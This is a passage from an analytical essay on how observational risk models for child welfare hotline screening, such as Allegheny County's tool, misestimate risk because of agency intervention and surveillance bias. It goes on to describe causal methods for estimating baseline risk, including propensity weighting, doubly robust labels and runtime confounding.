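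The designers also considered the objection that investigations might prevent placements. If so, they wrote, placement should be less common among screened-in children than among screened-out ones. They answered that if a substantial share of placements was inevitable, a good screening system should have a high placement rate among the children it screens in. This argument works for inevitable placements, because the treatment effect on them is zero, but not for a child who would enter care without help and can stay at home with it. Such a child has a high baseline risk but a low risk of placement after an investigation, so the tool will tend to give a low score to a family that has much to gain from being screened in.

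Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that standard predictive methods cannot show whether an intervention would help. They write that such methods "model the data as it is, not as it might be." But in the same passage they discuss knowing that a child will enter care "if one does not intervene", whereas the tool estimates the chance of placement after the agency has intervened by investigating.

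### Why accuracy on investigated cases is weak evidence about the rest

The AUC of 0.76 comes from comparing investigated children only with one another, but the tool scores children before anyone decides whether to investigate.

A model may rank investigated children better because it has more data about them. Coston and colleagues point out that screeners are more likely to screen in a report if the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, and such a history leaves a longer record. The model may distinguish high from low risk well among these families but poorly among families with short records.

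Selective investigation can also make a model rank families in the wrong order. Suppose an agency investigates all 100 reports it receives about families with long records, and 20 lead to a placement. It also receives 500 reports about families with almost no record, but investigates only the 50 in which the caller described something alarming, and 15 of these lead to a placement. Among the investigated cases, the placement rate is 20% for families with long records and 30% for families with almost none, so the model ranks the second group as riskier. Investigating the other 450 reports would have led to only 9 more placements, which would have made that group's rate 4.8%. The model has an AUC of 0.56 on the investigated cases, but the same model would have an AUC of 0.34 on all 600 reports if the agency had investigated every one.

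Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in heart patients. They fitted three models to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterization, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The models predicted which patients would later have a stent or bypass operation, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. When the researchers applied the models to patients whose doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test, the AUCs for serious cardiac events within 30 days were between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

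Their explanation is that a patient with a normal-looking ECG usually has the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have disease more often than patients with normal ECGs in general, and the models learned this pattern. The two sets of AUCs are for different outcomes, which could explain some of the drop. But other models, fitted to types of heart attack that are more visible on an ECG, had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the same events in the same untested patients. The ECGs clearly contained useful information that the first three models had used incorrectly.

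Version 1 of the Allegheny tool was vulnerable to this problem because it did not use the allegation, which call screeners relied on heavily. Version 2 added categories of allegation, which should help, though a category such as "neglect" leaves out most of what a caller says.

The evidence from Allegheny is more reassuring than the heart study, but indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues fitted one model to the county's placement outcomes and another to its screening decisions. The placement model gave relatively low risks to the children whom screeners would almost certainly have screened out, so its predictions for them do not seem badly wrong. But this shows only that the model's predictions match the screeners' decisions, and the screeners could be wrong about the same families. There were also few such children, because the records made many screen-ins but few screen-outs easy to predict.

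In preliminary results, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the models also performed well on screened-out children whom the agency investigated after someone soon called about them again. But these children worried a second caller and then a screener, so they may have little in common with screened-out children about whom nobody called again.

Hospital records avoid part of the problem, because a child can go to hospital with an injury whatever the screener decided. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared Version 2's scores with later hospital visits for all 82,211 child-referrals, including the screened-out ones. After a high-risk referral, the odds of a visit for any injury were 1.73 times as high as after other referrals, and the odds of a visit for an abuse injury were 1.46 times as high. The score therefore carries some information about harm that does not depend on an investigator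 finding it. But the comparison pools investigated and screened-out children, so a strong association in the first group could hide a weak one in the second. Hospital records also leave out any injury that an investigation prevented.

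## When recorded outcomes overstate risk instead

If treatment made the recorded outcome more likely, the observational model overestimates baseline risk instead of underestimating it. This can happen even when the agency helped the family, because new reports, findings and placements depend on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it.

### More people watching the family

Suppose the agency screens in the report about Sam Hale. An investigator visits the home and phones Sam's school, and afterwards a family support worker comes every week. The teacher and the support worker are probably mandated reporters, who must by law tell the agency if they suspect maltreatment. If Sam goes hungry again, one of them may well report it, whereas without the investigation perhaps nobody would have noticed.

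Researchers call this "surveillance bias". The extra call can come from a worker in the program or from someone that worker referred the family to, such as a therapist.

Ignoring mistaken reports, the re-referral rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the chance that someone reports it. Suppose an agency screens out 100 families and 40 of them come to further harm. If someone reports half of those cases, the re-referral rate is 20%. Now suppose the agency investigates the same families instead. The investigations cut the number of harmed families to 30, but closer watching raises the share reported to 75%. The re-referral rate rises to 22.5%, although harm has fallen by a quarter. A model fitted to the records of the investigated families will overestimate the 20% re-referral rate they would have had without an investigation, but its estimate will still be far below the 40% who would have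 come to harm.

### How large the surveillance effect is

Some researchers have put the effect at 50% or more. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017) traces that figure to a review of two small studies of home-visiting programs. In one, 5 of 67 visited children had a maltreatment report within a year, compared with 1 of 44 in the control group. Home visitors' concerns had led to three of the five reports. These numbers are too small to support a precise estimate.

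*Impact of Intervention Surveillance Bias on Analysis of Child Welfare Report Outcomes* (Chaffin and Bard, 2006) tested the effect in two larger samples. Over three years, 27% of 2,618 participants in three family programs had a new report, or 26% when reports made only by program staff were excluded. In a comparison of 9,514 participants in a statewide nurse-visiting program with 9,507 similar people outside it, surveillance accounted for at most 6% of the reports about participants. The effect was strongest while families were receiving services, whatever those services were.

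Drake and colleagues then used national records on 667,634 children from 35 states, none of whom entered foster care after their first report. Within three years, 37.6% of the children who had received services had a new report, compared with 29.8% of the others. If surveillance had inflated new reports by 50%, at least a third of the new reports would have to come solely from the mental health and social service workers watching the families. Those workers were the only people reporting 9.0% of the re-reported children who had received services and 7.4% of those who had not. From this difference, Drake and colleagues estimate that surveillance raised new reports about served children by 4.5% after three months and 1.8% after three years.

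*Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement* (Holland, Esserman and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect in Connecticut. The researchers matched 4,015 families in a home-visiting program with 15,870 similar families and compared how investigated reports changed in each group from the last six months of the program to the six months after it. They attributed any larger drop among the visited families to the end of surveillance. By this method, surveillance accounted for 25.6% of the investigated reports about visited families.

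The two methods count different things. Holland and colleagues read the reports on 194 visited families and found that home visitors had made only 10% of them. The rest of the 25.6% would have to come from other people whom the program had brought into contact with the family, and the national study would miss many of them. But some families may have left the Connecticut program because of a report, which would put a cluster of reports just before their departure even if nobody had been watching them more closely. The children in the program were also very young, with a median age of 1.2 years when their families left, so these families may not resemble families reported to a hotline.

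One argument against a large surveillance effect is that new reports tend to come from different kinds of sources. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, which followed children after a first report of neglect, found that 94% of re-referred children with known reporters had a later report from a different kind of source, for example a teacher after a doctor. The study notes that a teacher cannot look up the doctor's report in agency records. But an investigator may well call the school, and a teacher who gets that call could then watch the child more closely. The 94% figure is therefore good evidence against one hostile person repeatedly reporting a family, but weaker evidence against surveillance.

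Allegheny's re-referral figures can be used to estimate how large this error would be in a model. About half of the children in the county's data were screened in, and 45% of those had a new report within two years. If investigations only attracted attention, and raised reports by the national study's 1.8%, the rate without them would have been about 44.2%. An observational model would then overestimate baseline re-referral by 0.4 percentage points across all the children. If a quarter of the reports came from surveillance, as in Connecticut, the rate without investigations would have been about 33.5% and the overestimate would be nearly 6 points. The larger figure is probably too high for a two-year period, since much of the extra surveillance stops when services do. Even so, investigations would have to prevent a substantial number of new reports before the model underestimated re-referral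 again.

Shorter follow-up periods are more prone to this error because surveillance is strongest soon after the first report. The six-month re-referral outcome that Coston and colleagues used is therefore more prone to it than a two-year outcome.

None of these studies measures the surveillance that an investigation alone causes. The national data leave out screened-out reports, so the agency had already responded to reports about even the "unserved" children. The home-visiting studies concern programs that families can join without a hotline report.

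### What in-home services do to later reports

Families that receive services after an investigation often have more new reports than families that do not. Agencies offer services to the families they worry about most, so this difference alone is weak evidence about whether services work. In *Child welfare services and risk of child maltreatment rereports*, Fuller and Nieto (2014) tried to account for this with propensity score matching, which pairs served families with unserved ones that had the same estimated chance of receiving services. The served families were still significantly more likely to have a new report over the next 24 months.

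Fuller and Nieto suggest that services may not be effective enough to prevent further maltreatment. If they are right, a model trained on re-referral will not underestimate the risk of served families, at least on average. Surveillance could explain some of the result, but probably only a small part. Drake and colleagues estimate from national figures that it accounts for about 0.7 of the 7.7 percentage point difference between served and unserved children. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of the families that agencies chose to serve.

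Hidden confounding could also explain Fuller and Nieto's result, because matching can balance only what is in the records. In their earlier study, *Substantiation and Maltreatment Rereporting* (Fuller and Nieto, 2009), they matched children whose first report an investigator had confirmed with children whose report had not been confirmed, until no significant differences remained on the variables they had. The children with confirmed reports still had more new reports. The investigators had presumably seen something in those homes that the variables did not capture, and an agency would use the same knowledge when deciding whom to serve.

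Randomized trials avoid this problem, though they test particular programs rather than the mix of services an agency ordinarily provides. *Parenting Programs to Reduce Recurrence of Child Maltreatment in the Family Environment*, a systematic review, lists six studies that compared later physical abuse between groups. Two found a statistically significant difference. In one of these, parents and children described fewer cases of abuse in the treatment group, and their answers do not depend on whether anyone called a hotline.

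The evidence on neglect is less encouraging. Whitaker et al. (2020) tested SafeCare, a parenting program, and found small to medium improvements (0.25 to 0.46 standard deviations) in parents' support for good behavior, planning ahead and stress, but no difference on any indicator of neglect. Allegheny uses its tool mainly on reports of less serious neglect, so neglect is the harm that matters most for the tool.

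A large, general correction for in-home services is therefore hard to justify from these studies. Even if the services have a small effect on average, they could have a large effect for some families, such as those in which a parent's drug use is the main danger and treatment works.

### Foster care and later harm

The evidence that intervention reduces harm is stronger for foster care. Gross and Baron (2022), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, used the fact that Michigan assigns investigators to cases almost at random and that some investigators remove children more often than others. Two groups of children can therefore be alike at the outset, except that one group had stricter investigators. If that group does better later, and the choice of investigator affects children only through placement, the extra placements must be the reason.

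Measured this way, foster care improved children's safety and education. The outcomes included confirmed maltreatment, school attendance and math scores, the last of which surveillance cannot inflate. Most of the children went back to their parents, and the gains appeared after the children had left care. Gross and Baron infer that the parents had made improvements in the meantime. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that placement also substantially reduced arrests, convictions and imprisonment in adulthood.

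These results apply only to cases where investigators might disagree about removal, which made up roughly 5% of the nearly 120,000 investigations in the crime study. They don't cover children whom every investigator would remove or children whom none would. Foster care has also had worse effects in other places and periods, where economists have linked it to more criminal justice involvement and lower earnings.

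For the Michigan children in question, though, intervention made the bad outcome less likely, as the argument about underestimation requires, at least for a model fitted to later maltreatment or injury. A model that predicts placement has a different problem with these cases, because it counts the removal as the bad outcome.

We know least about the screening decision. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 20,000 children reported after the county introduced Version 2 with about 31,000 reported before it had any tool. The chance of another report within 180 days fell by 1.2 percentage points after a screen-in and by 1.4 points after a screen-out. The pandemic and several policy changes occurred between the two periods, and the two falls are too similar to suggest that investigations became better or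 worse at preventing new reports. The comparison also does not show how an investigation affects a family that the agency could have left alone.

### Whether placement measures harm

Gross and Baron's method works only because investigators differ in how readily they remove children from similar circumstances. Whether a child is placed in foster care therefore depends partly on who investigates. Critics of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool object more broadly that it predicts what the agency will do to a family rather than what will happen to the child.

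The most detailed criticism is *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The auditors had the model's weights, three months of scores from early 2021, and a data set from the county very similar to the one used to build Version 2. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues explain in a plain-language summary that the county treats removal as a sign that a child may be harmed, so a family with a higher chance of removal appears to need more intervention.

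The auditors refitted the model without certain kinds of records and checked how much worse it became at predicting removal:

- With all the records, the AUC was 0.739.
- Without juvenile probation records, it was 0.737.
- Without any item that marks a person permanently, such as ever having been in the county jail, it was also 0.737.
- Leaving out these items and behavioral health records together reduced the AUC by less than 0.01.

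In the version of the model the county used, a behavioral health record could still affect a family's score. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record, and scores were up to three points higher on the 20-point scale when the perpetrator had one. These records come from public agencies, so treatment that a parent pays for privately probably doesn't appear in them.

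The auditors conclude that including such records is a policy choice that brings almost no gain in accuracy. Their argument is strong if accuracy means predicting removal, but it leaves open whether the records help to predict harm. An AUC calculated from removals cannot show whether a diagnosis predicts removal because the parent's illness endangers the child or because the diagnosis makes caseworkers more inclined to remove the child. The auditors also question what "accuracy" can mean when the outcome is an action by the agency. The same doubt applies to the county's use of the AUC to defend the tool.

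The audit also describes how the display can make a family look riskier than the model's estimate for the alleged victim. In its example, three children in a household have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the alleged victim is the child with the score of 5. The tool uses the highest score, so the screener sees a "high-risk" label. The label is not wrong, because the county assesses every child in the household, but a screener could easily think it describes the alleged victim.

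The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The county's main response to the objection dates from 2019, when Allegheny County DHS acknowledged in its answers to common questions that it is difficult to find an outcome that is both independent of the child welfare system and common enough to predict. It called placement "reasonably independent" because a judge decides on it. In a later review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) kept to this view and did not mention the audit, but it listed several plans that would help, including studies of the tool's effect on child safety and a display with separate scores for different outcomes.

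Judges provide some protection against unjustified removals. But they can rule only on the petitions the agency files, so they cannot add cases that investigators missed. Court review also did not eliminate the differences between strict and lenient investigators in Michigan. Gross and Baron could make their comparison only because placement rates still differed between those investigators after judges had ruled. Allegheny's courts may work differently, but the county would need to show that.

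Because recorded outcomes depend on the agency's decisions, a risk score can be too high or too low. Suppose that 20% of families would come to serious harm without help, whether or not a parent has a jail record. Investigators are wary of parents with a record and remove children from 25% of those families, but from only 15% of the others. A model trained to predict placement would estimate the risk at 25% and 15%, too high for the first group and too low for the second. Services would then lower both figures, by different amounts if the agency helped one group more than the other.

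Some of the auditors went further in *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023). They describe investigations as frightening and intrusive, with questionable benefit to families, and note that most end without a finding of maltreatment. This view is compatible with the claim that models underestimate risk. If investigations and services seldom help, the treatment error is small. A model can then overestimate harm in families that the agency is quick to separate, while still underestimating the risk for a family that was helped.

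### What hospital records add

An outcome recorded outside the agency, such as hospital visits for injuries, would help show whether the scores are related to harm at all, because caseworkers and judges don't decide whether a child is injured. In the hospital comparison by Vaithianathan and colleagues, high-risk referrals had higher odds of a later visit, by a factor of 1.73 for any injury and 1.46 for an abuse injury.

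A separate study by several of the same researchers covered children referred between April 2010 and May 2016. Contemporary Pediatrics reported that 2.0 per 1,000 high-risk children had injuries linked to abuse, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 low-risk children. This tenfold difference looks more impressive than an odds ratio of 1.46, partly because it leaves out the children between those two groups. Both rates are low, and about 998 in 1,000 high-risk children had no such injury on record.

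The same study found no relationship between the scores and cancer. If high-scoring children simply went to hospital more often, or had records that were easier to link, the scores would have a spurious association with almost any diagnosis. Cancer is rare in children, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The result also doesn't rule out poverty as an explanation, because poverty may expose children to more accidents without giving them cancer.

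Version 1's placement score was similarly associated with self-harm. According to the county's 2019 answers, 0.65% of children with the top score had a hospital visit for a self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest score. Age could account for part of this gap, since small children rarely harm themselves.

Together, these results are good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. There is no obvious reason why a tool that only predicted which parents caseworkers disliked would also predict injuries. But the treatment problem remains, because hospitals have no record of injuries that were prevented by helping the family.

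The earlier type A and type B families show how this could mislead a validation study. Suppose their injuries follow the same pattern as their other outcomes but are a hundred times rarer. Without an investigation, type A children would have 6 injuries per 1,000 and type B children would have 3. The agency investigates 90% of type A families, which cuts their rate to 2, and 10% of type B families, which cuts theirs to 2.5. The hospital then records 2.4 injuries per 1,000 for type A and 2.95 for type B. These data would appear to confirm an observational model that wrongly ranks type B as riskier.

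The hospital comparison can therefore show that a score is related to harm under the agency's past practice, but it cannot identify a family whose risk looks low because help worked.

Surveillance can also affect hospital records. A caseworker may tell a parent to have a bruise examined, and a doctor who knows about an investigation may be quicker to suspect abuse. A count of visits for any injury depends less on doctors' suspicions than a count of visits classified as abuse, but it includes many ordinary accidents.

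The table gives the likely direction of each error when an analyst uses a recorded outcome to estimate the harm a child would suffer if the agency screened out the report.

| Recorded outcome | If intervention prevented harm | If intervention led to closer watching | If the outcome depends on agency decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | Score too low | Score too high | Little direct effect, since callers decide |
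| Finding of maltreatment | Score too low | Score too high | Either direction, depending on how readily investigators confirm reports about such families |
| Placement | Score too low if services kept the child at home | Score too high | Either direction, depending on how readily the agency seeks removal |
| Hospital visit for any injury | Score too low | Slightly too high if caseworkers send more children for treatment | Little direct effect |
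| Hospital visit for an abuse injury | Score too low | Score too high if doctors become more suspicious | Little direct effect, though doctors' judgments matter |

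## How models are trained on the risk a family would face without intervention

The agency's response can change every outcome in the table above, so no choice of outcome is enough on its own to produce a model of baseline risk. The analyst also has to decide which screening decision the prediction should assume, then train the model to predict the outcome under that decision.

### Which risk to predict

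A hotline agency could reasonably want a model to predict baseline risk (E[Y0 | X]), the risk if it investigates (E[Y1 | X]), or the expected benefit of investigating, which is the difference between them (E[Y0 − Y1 | X]). The same families can rank differently on each of these measures. The table adds an invented type C to the earlier type A and type B families. Type C families are in the most danger, but an investigation helps them only a little.

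| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Risk if screened in | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Expected benefit | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the agency can investigate only one type of family, it would choose type C based on baseline risk and type A based on expected benefit. If it can investigate two, it would choose types A and C based on either measure. If it instead ranked families by their risk if screened in, it would choose types C and B and leave out type A, the families it could help most.

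The risk under a proposed action is the right target when the decision-maker only needs to know how that action will turn out. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a bank that wants to know whether an applicant would repay the loan it is considering. A child welfare agency that has already decided to investigate might use this target to identify families who will probably need more than its usual services, but the target is a poor guide for deciding whom to investigate.

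The argument for using expected benefit is that it prevents the most harm with a limited number of investigations. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that baseline risk is only half of what is needed to calculate expected benefit. But they accept that there can be good reasons to use baseline risk, because prioritizing the people in most need fits common ideas of fairness. They want agencies to state which goal they are pursuing, since this is often unclear in practice. They give the example of supervised release before a criminal trial. Under some official guidance, courts should use the least restrictive conditions that will work, while other guidance directs limited resources to the people least likely to succeed.

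A decision can also depend on how a person would fare without the intervention, which a measure of benefit leaves out. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova note that a doctor may recommend an invasive procedure to one patient but not to another who would benefit equally, because the second has a good chance of recovering without it.

How much the choice matters in practice depends on whether the people at highest risk also benefit most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined this in five randomized trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most, people at higher baseline risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the estimates were imprecise, and the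 job training trial showed almost no relationship. Choosing people by baseline risk tended to do better than choosing at random, though the difference was not statistically clear in any trial.

The Tennessee trial was the only one in which choosing people by predicted benefit was clearly better than choosing them by baseline risk. In the others, the data were too limited to predict who would benefit. Sharma and Wilder simulated much better predictions by ranking people with information about their actual outcomes. Choosing by benefit then did clearly better in all five trials, and it stayed ahead even when they gave a person at the 75th percentile of risk twice the weight of a person at the 25th. No agency could have this information in advance, so the simulation shows what benefit targeting might achieve with far better data.

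None of these trials concerned child welfare, where benefit is harder to predict. If the outcome is re-referral, Y1 includes any calls that the investigation itself prompted. In the earlier surveillance example, investigations reduced harm but raised the re-referral rate, so a model of expected benefit would wrongly treat them as harmful. Baseline risk avoids this problem because it is the risk without an investigation, though re-referral still misses unreported harm.

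Baseline risk also means the same thing when the agency starts to intervene more or less often, or when an agency elsewhere adopts the model. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that predicts recorded outcomes can fail in both cases.

For hotline screening, baseline risk is therefore the most defensible target at present. It fits the agency's duty to find the children in most danger, and it requires estimating only one of the two possible outcomes. An agency that adopts it will probably still investigate some families like type C, whom it can do little to help.

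### What the analyst has to assume

The analyst can't observe Y0 for a family the agency investigated, so they have to infer it from families the agency screened out. Coston and colleagues set out three assumptions that make this inference possible.

The first assumption, consistency, is that the recorded outcome of a screened-out family is its Y0. This includes assuming that the decision about one family does not affect another family's outcome. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable for investigations, except among siblings, so they give every child in a family the same value of T. Consistency also requires "screened out" to have a definite meaning. If the agency refers some screened-out families to a community program, for example, Y0 includes the program's effect on them.

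The second assumption is that there is no hidden confounding. This means that among families with the same recorded features, those the agency screened in would have had the same rate of bad outcomes, if left alone, as those it screened out. The assumption can hold even if screeners investigate type A families nine times as often as type B families, as long as their choices within each type do not depend on unrecorded signs of danger.

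Data cannot confirm the assumption that call screeners did not act on unrecorded signs of danger. Coston and colleagues argue that it may be reasonable in Allegheny County because their data contained most of what screeners use, including the type of allegation and the worker's own ratings of risk and danger. Liu and colleagues note that a person's demeanor, for example, could influence a caseworker without appearing in the data. If screeners did act on unrecorded signs of danger, the screened-out families would be safer than the rest, and the estimate of baseline risk would be too low.

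The third assumption, overlap, is that the agency screens out at least some families of every kind, so pi(X) is always below 1. Analysts can drop the kinds of cases that the agency almost always investigates. Coston and colleagues say these cases don't need a risk score, because the worker already knows what to do. Families that the agency never investigates are not a problem for estimating baseline risk, since all their outcomes are Y0. They would be a problem for a model of expected benefit, which needs examples of both decisions.

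With these assumptions, baseline risk can be written in terms of recorded data:

**E[Y0 | X] = E[Y0 | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]**

The first step relies on the absence of hidden confounding, so among families with the same features, the average Y0 for those screened out equals the average for all. The second relies on consistency, so the recorded outcome Y can replace Y0 for screened-out families. Overlap ensures that some families with those features were screened out.

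Suppose an agency received reports about 1,000 type A families and screened out 100 of them, 60 of which had a bad outcome. The formula gives all 1,000 families a baseline risk of 0.60, although their recorded rate of bad outcomes is 0.24.

The formula works only for outcomes that a screened-out family can have, which is why Coston and colleagues chose re-referral over placement.

### Training on screened-out families

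The simplest procedure follows directly from the formula:

1. Collect past hotline reports that are old enough for the whole follow-up period to have ended.
2. Keep only the features that the agency knew before it made the screening decision.
3. Remove every report that the agency screened in.
4. Fit a model that predicts the recorded outcome from the remaining features.
5. Use this model to score all new reports.

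Any method that produces probabilities works for step 4. The re-referral model that Allegheny County dropped after Version 1 was already this kind of model.

Step 3 discards about half of the records in a county like Allegheny because their outcomes are Y1, which is not what the model is meant to predict.

A more serious concern is that the remaining families are not typical. With 1,000 families of each type, the agency in the earlier example would have screened out 100 type A families and 900 type B families. A model too simple to tell the types apart would predict a risk of 0.33 for everyone, the average rate among these 1,000 screened-out families, while the average baseline risk of all 2,000 families is 0.45.

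Analysts can correct this by weighting each screened-out family by 1/(1 − pi(X)). A type A family had a 10% chance of being in the training data, so its weight is 10. A type B family had a 90% chance, so its weight is about 1.1. The 100 type A families then count as 1,000, and so do the 900 type B families, which changes the simple model's estimate to 0.45.

Weighting makes less difference when the model is flexible enough to estimate each type separately, since it will arrive at 0.60 and 0.30 with or without weights. Coston and colleagues tried weighting on Allegheny's hotline data and saw no improvement. They suggest it was unnecessary because they had enough data and a flexible enough method, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Weighting also makes the results depend heavily on a few families. In this example, one type A family counts as much as nine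 type B families, so a few unusual type A outcomes could noticeably change the model.

### Training on every family, with the decision as an input

Another valid procedure is to fit a model to all the records, including those of screened-in families, with the screening decision T as an input. To score a new report, the analyst sets T to 0, whatever the agency is likely to do, so that the model predicts what would happen if the agency screened the report out.

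The advantage is that the model can learn from all the families how features such as a child's age relate to the outcome. But it must also learn how much an investigation changes the outcome, and for whom. A simple linear regression would usually estimate a single reduction in risk for every family. In the example, that estimate would be 22.5 percentage points, halfway between the true reductions of 40 points for type A and 5 points for type B. Setting T to 0 would then give type A a baseline risk of only 0.44. The analyst can avoid this by letting the effect of T vary with the other features.

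LASSO could even drop T from the model, which would leave an ordinary observational model.

Coston and colleagues appear to contradict this approach. In an appendix, they added T as an input to their observational model and tested it on simulated data. Treatment cut each person's risk by 90% in one version of the data and by half in another. The model still underestimated the baseline risk of treated cases, severely in the 90% version, and they concluded that including T does not properly control for the effect of treatment. Yet Zhang and Coston accept the same kind of model as valid, and Coston is an author of both papers.

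The difference almost certainly comes from the value of T at scoring. The researchers do not give this value in the appendix, but we would expect the model to underestimate risk for treated cases if they used each case's recorded decision. For a treated case, the model predicts risk after treatment (Y1) when T = 1 and baseline risk when T = 0. A real hotline could not use the recorded decision anyway, because the screener sees the score before deciding.

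Zhang and Coston reject a method that resembles the valid ones. It weights screened-in families by 1/pi and screened-out families by 1/(1 − pi), then fits a single model to both groups without T as a predictor. Researchers use these weights to estimate a treatment's average effect by comparing the two groups, but this model combines the groups and so predicts an equal mixture of Y0 and Y1.

The table shows what each procedure would estimate for the two types of family, with enough data and no hidden confounding.

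| Procedure | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline risk | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All families, without T (the observational model) | 0.24 | 0.295 |
| Screened-out families only | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All families, T set to 0, effect of T varies by type | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All families, T set to 0, same effect of T for both types | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| All families, T set to 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| All families, both groups weighted, without T | 0.40 | 0.275 |

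### Doubly robust labels

The procedures so far rely on a model of the outcome, a model of the screening decision, or both in sequence. A doubly robust estimate combines the two so that an error in one does not spoil the result. The analyst first fits a model to screened-out families to get a predicted baseline risk, s0, for every family. A second model estimates the propensity, pi. Every family then gets a new label in place of its recorded outcome:

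**Label = (1 − T)/(1 − pi) × (Y − s0) + s0**

Finally, the analyst fits a model that predicts these labels from the features.

For a screened-in family, 1 − T is zero, so the label is the predicted baseline risk and the recorded outcome has no effect. For a screened-out family, the label is that prediction plus a correction based on the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction.

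| Family | pi | s0 | Y | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | Any | 0.5 | Not used | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Screened out, with a new report | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | (1/0.2) × 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Screened out, without a new report | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | (1/0.8) × (−0.3) + 0.3 | −0.075 |

A label of 3.0 is not a probability. The agency screens out only one in five families of the second kind, so each screened-out family represents five. The outcome was 0.5 higher than predicted, and the formula multiplies this difference by five before adding back the prediction.

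These labels are acceptable because only their average matters. Suppose 100 families have a propensity of 0.8, a predicted risk of 0.5 and a true baseline risk of 0.6. The agency screens in 80 of them, who all get a label of 0.5. Of the 20 it screens out, 12 have a new report and get a label of 3.0, while 8 do not and get −2.0. The average of all 100 labels is (40 + 36 − 16)/100 = 0.6, which corrects the predicted risk of 0.5 to the true baseline risk.

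The average label is also correct when the prediction is right but the propensity is wrong. Suppose the predicted risk is right, at 0.6, but the analyst estimates the propensity as 0.5 instead of 0.8. The labels of the 20 screened-out families are now 1.4 or −0.6, and the average of all 100 is still 0.6. If both the prediction and the propensity are wrong in these ways, the average is 0.54, which is closer to the truth than the original prediction but still too low. In general, the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the two models. If both errors are small, their product is much smaller.

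None of this protects against hidden confounding. "Doubly robust" means the analyst has two chances to model the recorded data correctly, but the screeners may have used facts that neither model contains.

Standard classification software expects outcomes of 0 or 1, so an analyst using these unusual labels has to use a regression method that accepts any number. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek (2023), in *Orthogonal prediction of counterfactual outcomes*, also point out that a standard method trained on such labels may give predictions outside the range from 0 to 1. This is more likely when there are few similar families to balance out a label like 3.0.

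An analyst can replace a final prediction of 1.04 with 1 with little harm, but should not limit the labels themselves to the range from 0 to 1. In the example with a true risk of 0.6, changing 3.0 to 1 and −2.0 to 0 would reduce the average to 0.52 and remove most of the correction.

Vansteelandt and Morzywołek propose an alternative that keeps everything within range. It adjusts the first model's predictions until the correction term is close to zero. The final model then trains on recorded outcomes for cases where the decision of interest was made, and on the adjusted predictions for the rest. For a hotline, screened-out families would keep their recorded outcomes and screened-in families would get an adjusted baseline risk. The method performed adequately in simulations and on critical care data, though its theory assumes that the final predictions depend on only a few features and change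 fairly smoothly with them.

They also show that doubly robust labels are often unnecessary. If the model can use every relevant fact when it scores a new case, weighting the cases that received the decision of interest gives much of the same protection against small errors in the propensity. This was the situation in the main hotline study by Coston and colleagues, who trained their model on reweighted screened-out cases and used the doubly robust formula only to test it.

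### Facts that the model cannot use during the call

Sometimes a fact that influenced past screening decisions is in the training data but not available to the model when it scores a new call. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova call this "runtime confounding" and give the example of a child abuse hotline. The county records what the caller says, but in 2021 its case management software could not run speech or language models quickly enough to use this in a score. That limit may have eased since, but they also give policy reasons for leaving information out of a model. Agencies may want a model that people can understand, and may want the worker to judge immediate danger separately from the longer-term risk in the score. Agencies may also not want race to be an input, even if it affected past decisions.

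The usual response is to leave out the unavailable fact and train on screened-out families as before. This brings back hidden confounding, even though the agency has the fact in its records.

Suppose the administrative records of 200 past families look the same as the Hales'. In recordings of the calls about these families, 120 callers described something alarming. Among those 120 families, and among the other 80, screeners' choices did not depend on anything else relevant.

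| What the caller said | Families | Screened in | Screened out | New reports among screened-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something alarming | 120 | 105 | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Nothing alarming | 80 | 35 | 45 | 9 (20%) |
| All calls | 200 | 140 | 60 | 18 (30%) |

A model that ignores the calls would estimate a baseline risk of 30%, because it learns from the 60 screened-out families, most of whom had less alarming calls. The true figure for all 200 families is 44%. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova prove that such a model always underestimates the baseline risk if, among families with the same permitted features, the agency was more likely to screen in those who would have had a bad outcome without intervention. The error does not depend on whether investigations help.

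A two-stage method solves the problem:

1. Using all the facts, including the content of the call, fit a model of baseline risk to screened-out families. In the example, it gives 60% for alarming calls and 20% for the others.
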